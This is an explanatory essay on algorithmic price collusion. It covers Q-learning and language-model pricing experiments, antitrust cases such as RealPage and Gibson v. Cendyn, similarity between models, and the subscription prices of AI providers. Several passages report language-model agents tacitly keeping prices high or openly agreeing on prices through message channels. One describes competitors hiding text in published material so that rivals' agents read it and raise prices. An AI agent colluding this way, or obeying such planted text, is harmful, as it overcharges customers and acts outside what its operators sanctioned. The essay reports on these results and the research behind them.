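The program keeps a table with a row for each pair of prices the two sellers could have charged in the last period and a column for each price the program could charge now. With 15 possible prices per seller, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds the program's running estimate of what charging that column's price is worth after that row's pair of prices, counting both immediate and later profits.

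Every period the program finds the row for last period's prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes it picks a price at random, because it cannot learn the value of a price it has never tried. At first all its choices are random, and the random share then shrinks towards zero. Once the program has seen its profit and the rival's new price, it corrects the one cell it has just used:

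new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is the weight on new information, 0.15 in the main runs, and δ is what a dollar earned next period is worth now, 0.95. Suppose both sellers charged 1.66 last time. The program now tries 1.70, the rival does the same, and the program earns 0.30. If the old estimate was 5.00 and the best estimate in the row for "both charged 1.70" is 5.40, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.40), or about 5.06. The program will be slightly more likely to try 1.70 the next time both sellers have charged 1.66.

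This procedure makes it possible for the program to punish a rival's price cut, although nothing in it refers to collusion. The row depends on what the rival charged last time, so the program can settle on one price after a cut and a different price after no cut.

### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues put two such programs into a simulated market. The products were similar but not identical, each unit cost 1 to make, and customers drifted towards the cheaper product or bought nothing if both were dear. Two sellers who each maximised their current profit would charge about 1.47. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. The result is a score that compares average profit with those two benchmarks:

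profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the sellers made as much profit as a monopolist would. The experimenters tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and amount of random experimentation, with 1,000 sessions for each. Average scores ranged from 0.7 to 0.9.

High profits alone do not show collusion, so the experimenters then tested how the programs would respond to cheating. Once a pair had settled down, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period, then let it set its own price again. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price by about 13% in the next period, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of how deep the forced cut had been. The first program also kept its price low in that period, although its rival's price had still been high when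 it cheated. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the cheater's discounted profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering, which is hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to their resting point.

Programs made only modest extra profits if they had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish a rival's price cut, or if they gave little weight to future profits, and so gained little from punishing one. At a δ of 0.35 the score was 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the coarse price grid.

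With three sellers the score fell from 85% to 64%, and with four it was 56%. Older laboratory experiments with human sellers almost never found tacit collusion among four or more, though some recent ones have. The largest obstacle to collusion was a competitor that entered and left at random, which lowered the score to below 60% and made punishments so mild that cheating was often profitable. Several companies have entered the AI frontier in a few years, so this variant is probably closer to the AI market than the one with two fixed sellers.

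### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but it is not known when each station adopted it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred the dates from prices by looking for a structural break (an abrupt and lasting change) in each station's signs of algorithmic pricing. Most breaks fell around the time the software spread.

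A station might buy the software because its local market was already changing, in which case its margins might have risen anyway. To account for this, the economists used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters as an instrument, a predictor of a station's adoption that should not depend on conditions at that station.

In the 2020 working paper, Assad put the increase in margins at 9% for stations with local competitors and found none for stations without. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. (A margin is the gap between price and cost, so the increase at the pump was much smaller in percentage terms.)

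The comparison with lone stations is the most persuasive part, because software that merely predicted demand better should have helped those stations too. But the study infers adoption instead of observing it, and it has no direct evidence that any petrol brand or software firm behaved anticompetitively. Prices can also rise without any scheme to punish firms that undercut. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts how Brown and MacKay showed that when one firm adopts faster pricing technology than its rivals, prices go up for all sellers. A petrol station, for example, gains little from a price cut that its neighbour will match within minutes.

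### Doubts about the simulations

Q-learning is very slow. At mid-range settings, pairs in the Calvano experiment needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is eight years if a period lasts five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that prices began to rise long before that, and that a firm could train its program in a simulator first. But the coordination was specific to each pair. When they rematched trained programs with new partners, the score fell from 85% to about 20%. The programs recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original time, though that still meant thousands of periods in a live market. Calvano and colleagues concede that the time scale is still an open issue.

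The outcome also depends on the program's design. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) matched seven standard learning programs against each other in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller takes every customer. After ten million periods, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve a program called UCB had reached competitive prices. UCB gives extra weight to options it has rarely tried, and two copies of it kept prices near the ceiling. PPO, a more advanced program that aims at long-run profit, moved to competitive prices against five of its seven opponents, so that aim did not in itself produce high prices.

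*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this objection. In a two-seller market much like Calvano's, it finds that learning programs cannot collude if they avoid dominated prices, meaning prices that earn less than some other price whatever the rival charges. This does not contradict the Calvano experiment, whose programs evidently do not avoid such prices, but it means that a firm's engineers can choose a program that will not collude.

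It is also unclear whether the high prices are collusion. A program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that a price cut would raise its profit, and so keep its price high. Lee notes that Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, have shown how insufficient exploration can produce results that look collusive. Calvano and colleagues themselves raised this problem about an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which programs with no memory restricted their output even more than programs that could remember and punish.

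Their own programs do not fit that description well. Each program usually made within 0.5% of the best profit it could have made against its rival, so it had little to gain from a different strategy. Harsher punishment also went with higher profits across the settings they tried. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, have since repeated the forced cut with Q-learners in the same pricing game, and the rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the cheater had. In a simulated market for trading a financial asset, however, Q-learners went 86% of the way from competitive trading to the smaller orders that a cartel would place, even though the rival never reacted to cheating and cheating was profitable. A learning bias caused that result, so the sceptics are right about the trading game and Calvano is right about the pricing game.

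### Language models as price-setters

A language model is already trained before it sets any prices, so the objection about learning speed mostly does not apply. Fish and colleagues gave GPT-4 the two-seller market from the Calvano experiment. Each period, the model received a goal (maximise long-run profit), its costs, up to 100 periods of prices, and its own notes from the period before. It replied with a price. The instructions did not mention cooperation, the demand formula, or that the rival was also a computer. The two sellers could communicate only through their prices.

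After 300 periods, prices were above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions that the experimenters tried. When the instructions repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability, sellers earned close to monopoly profits. When they instead pointed out that pricing lower than a competitor usually sells more, sellers still charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Under each version, the model answered yes in 20 out of 20 tries when asked whether undercutting a competitor usually sells more, so a difference in information does not explain the gap.

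To find out why the model avoided price cuts, researchers rewound the simulations to an early period and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes about undercutting lowered prices by about as much. The model therefore avoided price cuts partly to prevent a price war, though only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in its plans mentioned one.

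Telling the models to prefer earlier profits to later ones should have made collusion harder, but it had no visible effect. The same tendency appeared in an auction where two bidders valued an item equally and competition should have driven bids up to the item's full value. Models told that lower bids bring higher profits kept 11.5% of the value, compared with 0.6% for models told that higher bids win more often.

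In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. The average price was 1.79, and profits were about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion by a small model as well, a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model built on the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. The experimenters drew the opening prices from within five cents of the competitive level to see whether the models would stay there.

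### High prices that nobody enforces

Fish and colleagues observed that their agents tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which they took as consistent with reward and punishment. Tran and Yu point out that a firm interested only in its current profit would also respond to a rival's price cut, lowering its own price by 29 to 44 cents for every dollar of the cut in this market. To separate the two explanations, they copied running markets, forced a price cut in one copy, and compared how the rival behaved in the two. They also multiplied all the money amounts by ten, because an agent that understands the market should adapt to a change of currency unit, while one that relies on a habit such as "charge about two dollars" will not.

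Of the nine models prompted to set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating, and it did so under the instructions that Fish and colleagues had used. It matched a rival's price cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions ended with cartel-like results. The other models mostly followed rules that ignored the market, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

They also trained a very small model against different kinds of rivals. Against a rival that copied its last price, the model learned to keep prices high but not to punish price cuts. Against a rival that cheated, it learned to match price cuts. When each trained model then played against a copy of itself, both pairs earned 96% of the possible extra profit, so prices and profits alone would not have distinguished them. But only the second pair would have resisted a cheater, and only in four of nine training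 runs.

Customers may not care why prices are high, since they pay them either way. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue on this ground that regulators should look at prices and not at the process behind them. But that process affects how long high prices last. Bichler and colleagues pitted a language model that was holding a high price against a learning program that stayed just below it. The program took 71% of the profit, and after about 200 periods the model stopped holding the high price and both prices fell.

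### Different sellers, different models

Most of these experiments set copies of one model against each other, but real competitors may use different software. Lee put the cheapest models of four developers into a market with four sellers, in eleven combinations. Markets in which all four sellers used Claude captured 79% of the possible extra profit, and those that used Gemini captured 72%. DeepSeek markets captured 24% and GPT markets none. (The sellers were imaginary shops, so the results concern how these models price other people's goods, not how Anthropic or Google prices AI.)

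Mixing the models did not generally reduce collusion. Only the market with one seller using each model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini opened with the highest price and pulled the others' prices up, but it earned less than DeepSeek and Claude because they priced a few cents below it. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five, consistent with Tran and Yu's finding that enforcement is rare.

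Keppo and colleagues found that collusion was much more fragile among agents based on DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how far prices ended above the competitive level. Patient agents were told to maximise profit over a long horizon, and short-sighted agents over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
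| One language model, one Q-learner | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

A difference in model size did not help customers, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Collusion among Q-learners had declined only gradually as the number of sellers grew, but here it nearly vanished with five sellers.

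### Dividing markets and talking

Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. Lee describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024) in which two firms run by OpenAI models sold the same two goods, each with a cost advantage in one. Without communicating, each firm stopped selling the good that the other made more cheaply. Competition would also lead to some specialisation, since the cheaper producer would win more customers, but complete withdrawal leaves each firm without a competitor.

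A follow-up by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) paired models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the same setting. Mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, according to Lee. Telling the models not to collude did not help, but an outside enforcement mechanism did. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion. Because these results differ, a company would need to test such an instruction before relying on it.

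All of these agents could signal only through the market. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes simulated sellers that could also post a message with each price. In one run they raised prices gradually and converged on 15 by the tenth turn. In another they agreed on 15 in the first turn, and wrote about working together and avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues cite a similar result from the company Andon Labs, whose agents used the communication channels available to them to collude. This is explicit collusion, except that the parties were programs. Messages between rivals' agents also leave the kind of record that US courts look for, unlike a pattern of prices.

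### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the agent sees. Bichler and colleagues tested language models in two set-ups in the market where the cheapest seller makes all the sales. In the first, which follows Fish, the model saw both sellers' full price history and set a price every period, and prices stayed high. In the second, prices fell to the competitive region when the model received a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 periods and replied with a range of prices with a probability for each.

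They then changed one feature at a time in the milder market used by Calvano. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the full record with a summary lowered prices most, though individual runs varied widely. At least 96% of the models' notes discussed the rival when they had full records, compared with at most 6% when they had summaries and hidden prices. A model that cannot see its rival's price cannot collude with it, so it searches for a price that sells.

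The choice of measure matters almost as much. In Lee's experiment, GPT sellers drifted to prices above the monopoly level and lost so many customers that they earned no extra profit. They would seem the most collusive of the four if judged only by price, but competitive if judged only by profit. They were neither, because pricing that high was a mistake. Tran and Yu's GPT-5.2 sessions have the same problem, with average prices above the monopoly level but only 27% of the possible extra profit.

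Model choice explains some of the remaining variation. In the trading market, GPT-5.5 with reasoning played almost exactly the competitive strategy, whereas a smaller model used a fixed rule that looked collusive or very competitive depending on the size of the market. Newer or more capable models do not consistently collude more or less. Prices are often high when a few sellers use language models that can see each other's prices, but there is much less proof that the models enforce those prices.

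### What carries over to AI providers

People set the list prices of AI plans and rarely change them. At one price change a month, the 850,000 periods that Q-learners needed would take about 71,000 years. Language models reach high prices within a few dozen periods, but even that would take several years, by which time a provider's models and competitors would have changed greatly. The experiments therefore do little to explain why two $20 plans cost the same.

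Automated pricing could be used elsewhere. None of the experiments simulates the sale of AI access, so any conclusions about it have to be inferred from the conditions under which the agents colluded: few sellers, visible prices and many rounds.

Usage limits meet the last condition. A provider could let software tighten or loosen subscribers' allowances by the hour as demand on its chips changes. But rivals cannot look up those allowances on a web page, and hiding the rival's price was one of the changes that reduced high prices most. The risk of collusion would grow if each provider's software continually measured the others' limits. Discounts for large customers are also private. An automated sales agent that negotiated them would be much like the agent with less data in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, where prices ended only 7% above the competitive level.

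Collusion is more plausible where customers use routers, software that sends each request to whichever model offers the best combination of price and quality. If providers let programs adjust their token prices in response, the market would closely resemble the simulations, with public prices, a handful of sellers and thousands of rounds. Routers would also make undercutting more rewarding, which should encourage competition, but the simulated agents that saw full price records kept prices up even where the cheapest seller took every customer.

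Much would depend on whether a person had to approve each price change. Bichler and colleagues mention that AI vendors already offer designs for merchant agents that prepare price changes for an operator to approve. Requiring approval slows the software down and means that someone at the company knows about each change.

Resale markets are the most like ordinary online retail. Several companies may run the same open-weight model and sell access to it through one marketplace, where the goods are nearly identical and everyone can see the prices. Repricing software is common in comparable settings. In 2015, more than a third of the vendors in a sample of over 1,600 best-selling Amazon products had automated their pricing, according to a study that Calvano and colleagues cite. A popular open-weight model with many hosts is probably safe, judging by how little prices rose with five sellers, but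 a model that only two or three companies resell would be at greater risk.

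## What if rivals rely on the same software or the same AI model?

Companies that resell the same open-weight model might also buy their repricing software from the same vendor. The vendor could then coordinate their prices even if they never spoke to each other. Coordination among rivals through a common supplier or adviser is called a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The supplier is the hub, its contract with each rival is a spoke, and an understanding among the rivals is the rim. Without a rim there are only ordinary supply contracts, so lawsuits often depend on whether the rivals had such an understanding.

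The hub may be pricing software that holds its clients' private data, or a language model that rivals separately ask for advice. When the rivals are AI providers, their own models may also behave alike without a common hub.

### How a common adviser changes prices

Suppose that A and B each sell a monthly plan that costs $5 per subscriber to serve. The number of subscribers each attracts, in millions, is

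10 − 0.4 × its own price + 0.2 × its rival's price.

If each maximises its own profit, both charge $20. A single owner of both companies would charge $27.50 for each plan.

| A's price | B's price | A's monthly profit | B's monthly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $20.00 | $90m | $90m |
| $27.50 | $27.50 | $101m | $101m |
| $21.88 | $27.50 | $114m | $76m |

Now both firms hire the same adviser. It might work out each firm's best reply to the other's current price. Starting from $27.50, it would recommend $21.88 to both, then $20.47, then $20.12, and soon $20, so sharing this adviser would not raise the price customers pay.

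If an adviser looked for the single price that would earn its clients the most when they all charged it, it would recommend $27.50. But if A expects B to follow that advice, A can ignore it, charge $21.88 and earn $114 million. The high price therefore lasts only if both clients follow the advice, whether because a contract obliges them to, the software makes refusal awkward, or they fear retaliation.

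A vendor can also hurt consumers without such a scheme. In *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), the economist Joseph Harrington modelled a developer that designs pricing software to maximise its own profit from selling it. In his model, prices followed changes in demand more closely, which raised the industry's profits and left consumers worse off, even though competition did not weaken.

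### RealPage and the landlords' data

RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends apartment rents. The federal government and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the plaintiffs alleged that two of RealPage's products drew on competing landlords' private records, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. They also alleged that built-in "guardrails" overrode the model in ways that tended to raise rents, and that rival landlords discussed pricing at RealPage's user meetings.

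In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied how pricing software affects rents. Landlords who used it raised rents faster in booms and cut them faster in busts, which better demand forecasts alone could explain. But where more landlords had adopted the software, rents were higher even in buildings without it. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the markup on each apartment, though this figure depends on their model of how landlords would have competed otherwise.

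RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025, and a judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). Under the settlement, RealPage's software generally may not use any of competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train the underlying models on private data, but only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. Existing models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state, and future models trained on private data may not estimate them for any area smaller than the whole country.

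RealPage must not stop or hinder a landlord who wants to reject a recommendation. If the software caps rent decreases, it must cap increases equally, and each landlord must choose its own limits. The property manager Willow Bridge, which runs more than 240,000 apartments, settled separately in July 2026. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a term that bars Willow Bridge from agreeing with a competing manager to use a particular pricing product.

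According to Newsday, RealPage settled with the government without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing, so no court has ruled that the conduct in that case was illegal. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that in October 2026 a court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million for renters who had sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Other claims continue, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* covers a dispute over whether the federal settlement also ended the states' case.

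The distinction between training a model and running it would also apply to language models. If a company pastes its unreleased price list into a chatbot and the developer trains the next version on that conversation, a competitor might receive advice that draws on that list. The Justice Department stresses that its terms fit the rental industry, where most leases last a year. AI access prices can change several times a year, so data might become outdated sooner.

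### Gibson v. Cendyn and the freedom to ignore advice

Hotel guests in Las Vegas brought a similar suit, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, but lost. They alleged that hotels on the Strip had conspired by licensing the same pricing software from Cendyn, and that the licences together raised room rates. A trial court dismissed both claims, and the guests dropped the hub-and-spoke conspiracy claim on appeal, according to Mondaq. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the other claim.

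The licences left each hotel free to set its own rates, and the guests did not claim on appeal that the software passed one hotel's confidential data to another. The court therefore saw only separate purchases of a similar tool. Under the rule, as Baker McKenzie (2025) summarises it, competitors do not break the law merely by each choosing similar pricing tools. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2026, Law360 reported.

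The ruling did not decide whether hotels that adopt the same software, each knowing that the others will, have agreed with one another, because the guests had abandoned the hub-and-spoke claim. Trial judges have disagreed about how to treat pricing software. In December 2023 the judge in the renters' case against RealPage applied the rule of reason. A year later a Seattle judge applied the per se rule in *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, another case about rents. The Seattle judge thought landlords could have formed an agreement by accepting the vendor's invitation to trade their private data for the ability to charge more.

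The rule that an invitation can supply the rim comes from a much older case about cinemas, *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing cinemas. Every letter listed all eight recipients, so each distributor knew that the others had received the same proposal. The Supreme Court held that the distributors had joined a conspiracy by going along with it, even if they had never discussed it with one another.

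The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion about software in *Eturas* (2016). The operator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies had sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts. The Court held that a court may presume that agencies aware of the message took part in collusion, unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it to the authorities or showed in some other way that they had not gone along with it. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it.

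### Sharing information without fixing prices

A hub can face an antitrust suit even if it doesn't recommend prices. Agri Stats, an Indiana data company, collected figures on prices, costs and production plans from the largest US meat processors and circulated reports based on them. Prosecutors normally use an exchange of information as evidence of a hidden price-fixing agreement, but in this case they challenged the exchange itself, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). Agri Stats agreed to a proposed settlement in May 2026.

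The Justice Department also pressed this theory that year in filings in private suits against turkey producers and makers of frozen potatoes, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). It argued that companies may be acting together if they supply data to a third party and expect their competitors to do the same. In its view, reports that contain only averages and past figures can still harm competition, and plaintiffs can rely on the companies' market power and the nature of the data, without a statistical comparison of prices before and after the data sharing. The department has also argued that software can distort prices even if nobody has to follow its advice, because it gives competitors a common starting point.

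The department took no position on whether the turkey and potato producers had broken the law, and courts need not adopt its views. But the theory is not new. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told one another, on request, the latest price they had quoted a particular customer. None had promised to charge any particular price, but the Supreme Court found that the exchange kept prices stable and broke the law.

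Under US agencies' health-care guidance, which other industries also followed, an information exchange was usually safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed and none supplied more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies have since withdrawn that guidance, and the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges* argues that companies now have no official guidance on such exchanges.

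Frontier providers would have struggled to meet the old test. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic alone accounts for more than half of business API spending. Averages also hide little when there are so few companies. If three providers each report their spare computing capacity and receive the average, each can multiply it by three and subtract its own figure to get the combined total of the other two. With two providers, each can work out the other's exact figure.

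Public data on AI prices and spending do not involve an agreement to exchange information. For example, Ramp uses its own customers' payments to produce public estimates of which AI companies businesses pay. The providers do not send Ramp their figures in the expectation that rivals will do the same. Such data may still make tacit collusion easier by shortening the time it takes to detect a rival's deviation.

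### The California and New York statutes

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, regulates "common pricing algorithms" in any industry. It defines these as methods that two or more people use and that draw on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. The law prohibits companies from using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, or while coercing someone else into adopting its recommendation, but merely using the same software is not an offence.

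The definition makes no exception for public data, so software that reads rivals' price pages could qualify. Commercial terms include the level of service, availability and output, so the act could cover software that sets AI usage allowances. The act also makes it easier to bring a claim. A plaintiff must still plausibly allege a conspiracy but need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, which federal judges have often looked for because of *Twombly*.

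New York's law, in force since December 2025, is stricter but applies only to housing. It covers software that collects rents, lease dates or occupancy from several owners, processes the information and recommends terms. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such advice breaks the law, whether the data are public or private and even if the landlord was free to reject the advice. A similar law for AI would ban software that the Ninth Circuit would probably allow.

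### Asking the same chatbot

Suppose A and B have no pricing vendor, but their managers separately ask the same language model what to charge. Both describe a $20 plan, rising costs and a competitor at the same price. The model suggests $25 to each, and both follow the suggestion.

This looks lawful under the reasoning in *Gibson*. Neither manager saw the other's data, had to take the advice, or knew that the other had asked. Prompers, Ford and colleagues reach the same conclusion about parallel conduct by AI agents in *Agentic AI*, but add that under EU guidelines a company is responsible for its algorithm as it would be for an employee.

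The position would change if the model could tell that it was advising both companies. It could then infer that identical answers would lead them to charge the same price, and so recommend the $27.50 from the earlier example. The position would also change if someone planted a message for an AI agent to read. Prompers and colleagues describe competitors hiding text in material they regularly publish, so that one another's agents read it and raise prices on a set date. A platform that carried such messages between competitors could be a hub in the legal sense.

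In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (2025), software engineers Nikhil Jain and Meghana Kiran had Google's Gemini decide how much of two products each of two companies should make over ten rounds. Each company had taken over one product after two rounds when the instructions were about efficiency, but they had specialised only partially by the fifth when the instructions were about beating the competitor. The test is too small to settle much, and companies can specialise because it is efficient, without colluding. The test also didn't include companies using different models. In the experiments that did, mixing models did not generally make prices more competitive, so sharing a model may matter less than using models that reason in similar ways.

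AI providers are unlikely to ask a rival's model how to set their prices, since they have their own models and would not want to reveal their plans. Whether their models would give the same advice depends on how alike the models are.

### Do models from different developers behave alike?

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests and a task in which models screened job applications. Models often agree because they are right, so the researchers measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Errors were more alike when models shared a developer or an architecture, but large and accurate models made similar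 mistakes even when they shared neither.

A comparison like this has to allow for accuracy, because two very good models rarely disagree. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues used a score of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they actually agree on 88%, a simplified score that counts only right and wrong answers is (88 − 82) / (100 − 82), or about 0.33. The full score also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased.

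Faulty tests may explain part of this. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that 6.49% of the questions in one widely used test contain errors. If a model scores 90%, these questions could account for more than half of the answers marked wrong, and two good models may well choose the same sensible answer to them. Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others, for people as well as machines.

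Models also resemble one another in open-ended writing, where there is no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users. When they asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Responses from different models were on average 71% to 82% similar on a measure of closeness in meaning. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave creativity tests to models and people for *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), and the models' answers resembled one another far more than the people's did.

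These findings do not extend to every kind of behaviour. Models that choose the same wrong answer to a quiz question may still price very differently, as Claude and GPT did in Lee's experiment.

### Why the models converge

Developers train on much the same public text, which contains common metaphors and mistakes. Some of that text now comes from other models. Developers may also deliberately train a new model on the answers of a rival's model, with or without permission, and the new model then picks up some of the rival model's tendencies along with its skills.

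Common benchmarks also tend to make rival models more alike, since companies that compete on the same tests improve the same skills. Many benchmarks now use a language model as the judge, and Goel and colleagues found that these judges prefer answers from models similar to themselves, even after accounting for capability. A developer that tunes its model to score well with a popular judge will tend to make it resemble that judge.

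AI providers can also end up with similar safety policies without contacting one another. Every major provider has its own reasons to refuse help with biological weapons: the law, its reputation and a wish not to contribute to a disaster. Policies on less extreme requests can converge too, because companies hire from the same pool of staff, read one another's published rules and fear the same lawsuits.

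### From alike models to alike companies

People decide a provider's prices, releases and usage limits, but similar models affect those decisions by making it easier for customers to switch. Suppose that in the earlier example the plans of A and B become so alike that the same price difference leads three times as many subscribers to switch. Their competitive price falls from $20 to $14, while the price a single owner of both would charge stays at $27.50.

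Similarity between models therefore benefits customers as long as the companies compete. If they collude, it raises the overcharge from $7.50 to $13.50, which makes an understanding on price more valuable to them. It also makes the understanding slightly harder to keep, because the profit from undercutting rises from $114 million to $158 million. If rivals respond within a month by returning permanently to the competitive price, the weight each company must place on next month's profit to keep colluding rises from 0.53 to 0.61.

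The effect on quality and choice is less welcome. Suppose a security engineer asks for a working attack on their own system and every provider's model refuses. The engineer is no better off than if the providers had agreed to refuse. Switching providers does not help, though a good enough open-weight model might. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, analyses a related problem in hiring. Employers who all rank candidates with the same algorithm can end up with worse hires overall than if they had each used a less accurate method of their own. An applicant whom the algorithm misjudges is also turned down by every employer.

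Under US law, parallel refusals are not collusion if each company would refuse regardless of what its rivals did. If a provider wanted to sell the capability and could have done so safely and profitably, but held back because it expected the others to hold back too, that would be tacit collusion, though still not an agreement.

A common supplier could turn similar refusals into a hub-and-spoke arrangement. For example, several providers might buy their safety filter from one vendor, which uses confidential data from all of them to decide what the filter blocks. If each provider can loosen the filter when its customers complain, the arrangement is close to *Gibson*. If the contract forbids loosening it, and each provider signed knowing that its rivals had accepted the same condition, the arrangement is much closer to *Interstate Circuit*.

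## Do AI providers' prices look coordinated?

OpenAI and Anthropic charge identical monthly fees for several of their subscription plans, which could make customers suspect coordination. But the prices developers pay per token vary several-fold between companies, and the price of any given level of capability has fallen steeply.

### The $20, $100 and $200 plans

The table shows when each company first sold an individual plan at each price. Several dates come from the *Class Action Complaint* (2025) that ChatGPT subscribers filed against Microsoft and from Karl Kahn's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) against Anthropic.

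| Monthly price | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | February 2023 | September 2023 |
| $100 | 2026 | April 2025 |
| $200 | December 2024 | April 2025 |

Google came in at $19.99 in February 2024, though it launched its top plan at $249.99 in May 2025.

When OpenAI chose to charge $20 a month for a ChatGPT subscription, no major rival was selling one, so OpenAI had nobody to collude with. Anthropic launched its own $20 subscription seven months later and probably just copied OpenAI's price. Charging more would have meant persuading customers that Claude was better, and charging less might have suggested that it was worse.

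Economists call a round price like $20 a focal point, meaning a choice people converge on without talking because it stands out. Rivals can arrive separately at $20, $100 or $200, so matching prices are weak evidence of explicit collusion. They are no evidence against tacit collusion, because firms that cannot talk need an obvious price to settle on. One plaintiff in the Microsoft case had subscribed to ChatGPT Plus since February 2023 and was still paying $20 in October 2025. Firms might leave a price unchanged for that long because they feared retaliation from rivals or because customers had got used to it.

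Common costs are a weak explanation for why OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $20. The two companies depend on much the same chips, so their prices should move together as costs change, but the price has stayed at $20 while the cost of answering a question has fallen. A shortage of computing capacity would push prices up, but neither shared costs nor a shortage gives two companies a reason to choose exactly the same price.

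The $100 plan is the hardest to explain as collusion. For about a year only Anthropic offered one, so a ChatGPT user who needed more than the $20 plan had to pay $200 or switch to Claude. Colluding firms would have had reason to leave that gap, but OpenAI introduced its own $100 plan.

### A usage limit is a hidden price

A provider can leave its fee at a round number and still change the real price by changing the usage allowance. Providers seldom publish the allowance in comparable units.

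*Kahn v. Anthropic*, filed in June 2026, shows how much the two prices can differ. Anthropic sold its $100 plan as "5x" and its $200 plan as "20x" the usage of the Pro plan. In July 2025 it emailed subscribers to announce weekly limits. According to the complaint, it told Pro users to expect 40 to 80 hours a week with its Sonnet 4 model, users of the $100 plan 140 to 280 hours, and users of the $200 plan 240 to 480. (The totals can exceed the 168 hours in a week because a subscriber can run several sessions at once.) Each group saw only its own figures. Kahn's lawyers compared them and found that the two plans offered 3.5 and 6 times the Pro plan's hours, instead of 5 and 20.

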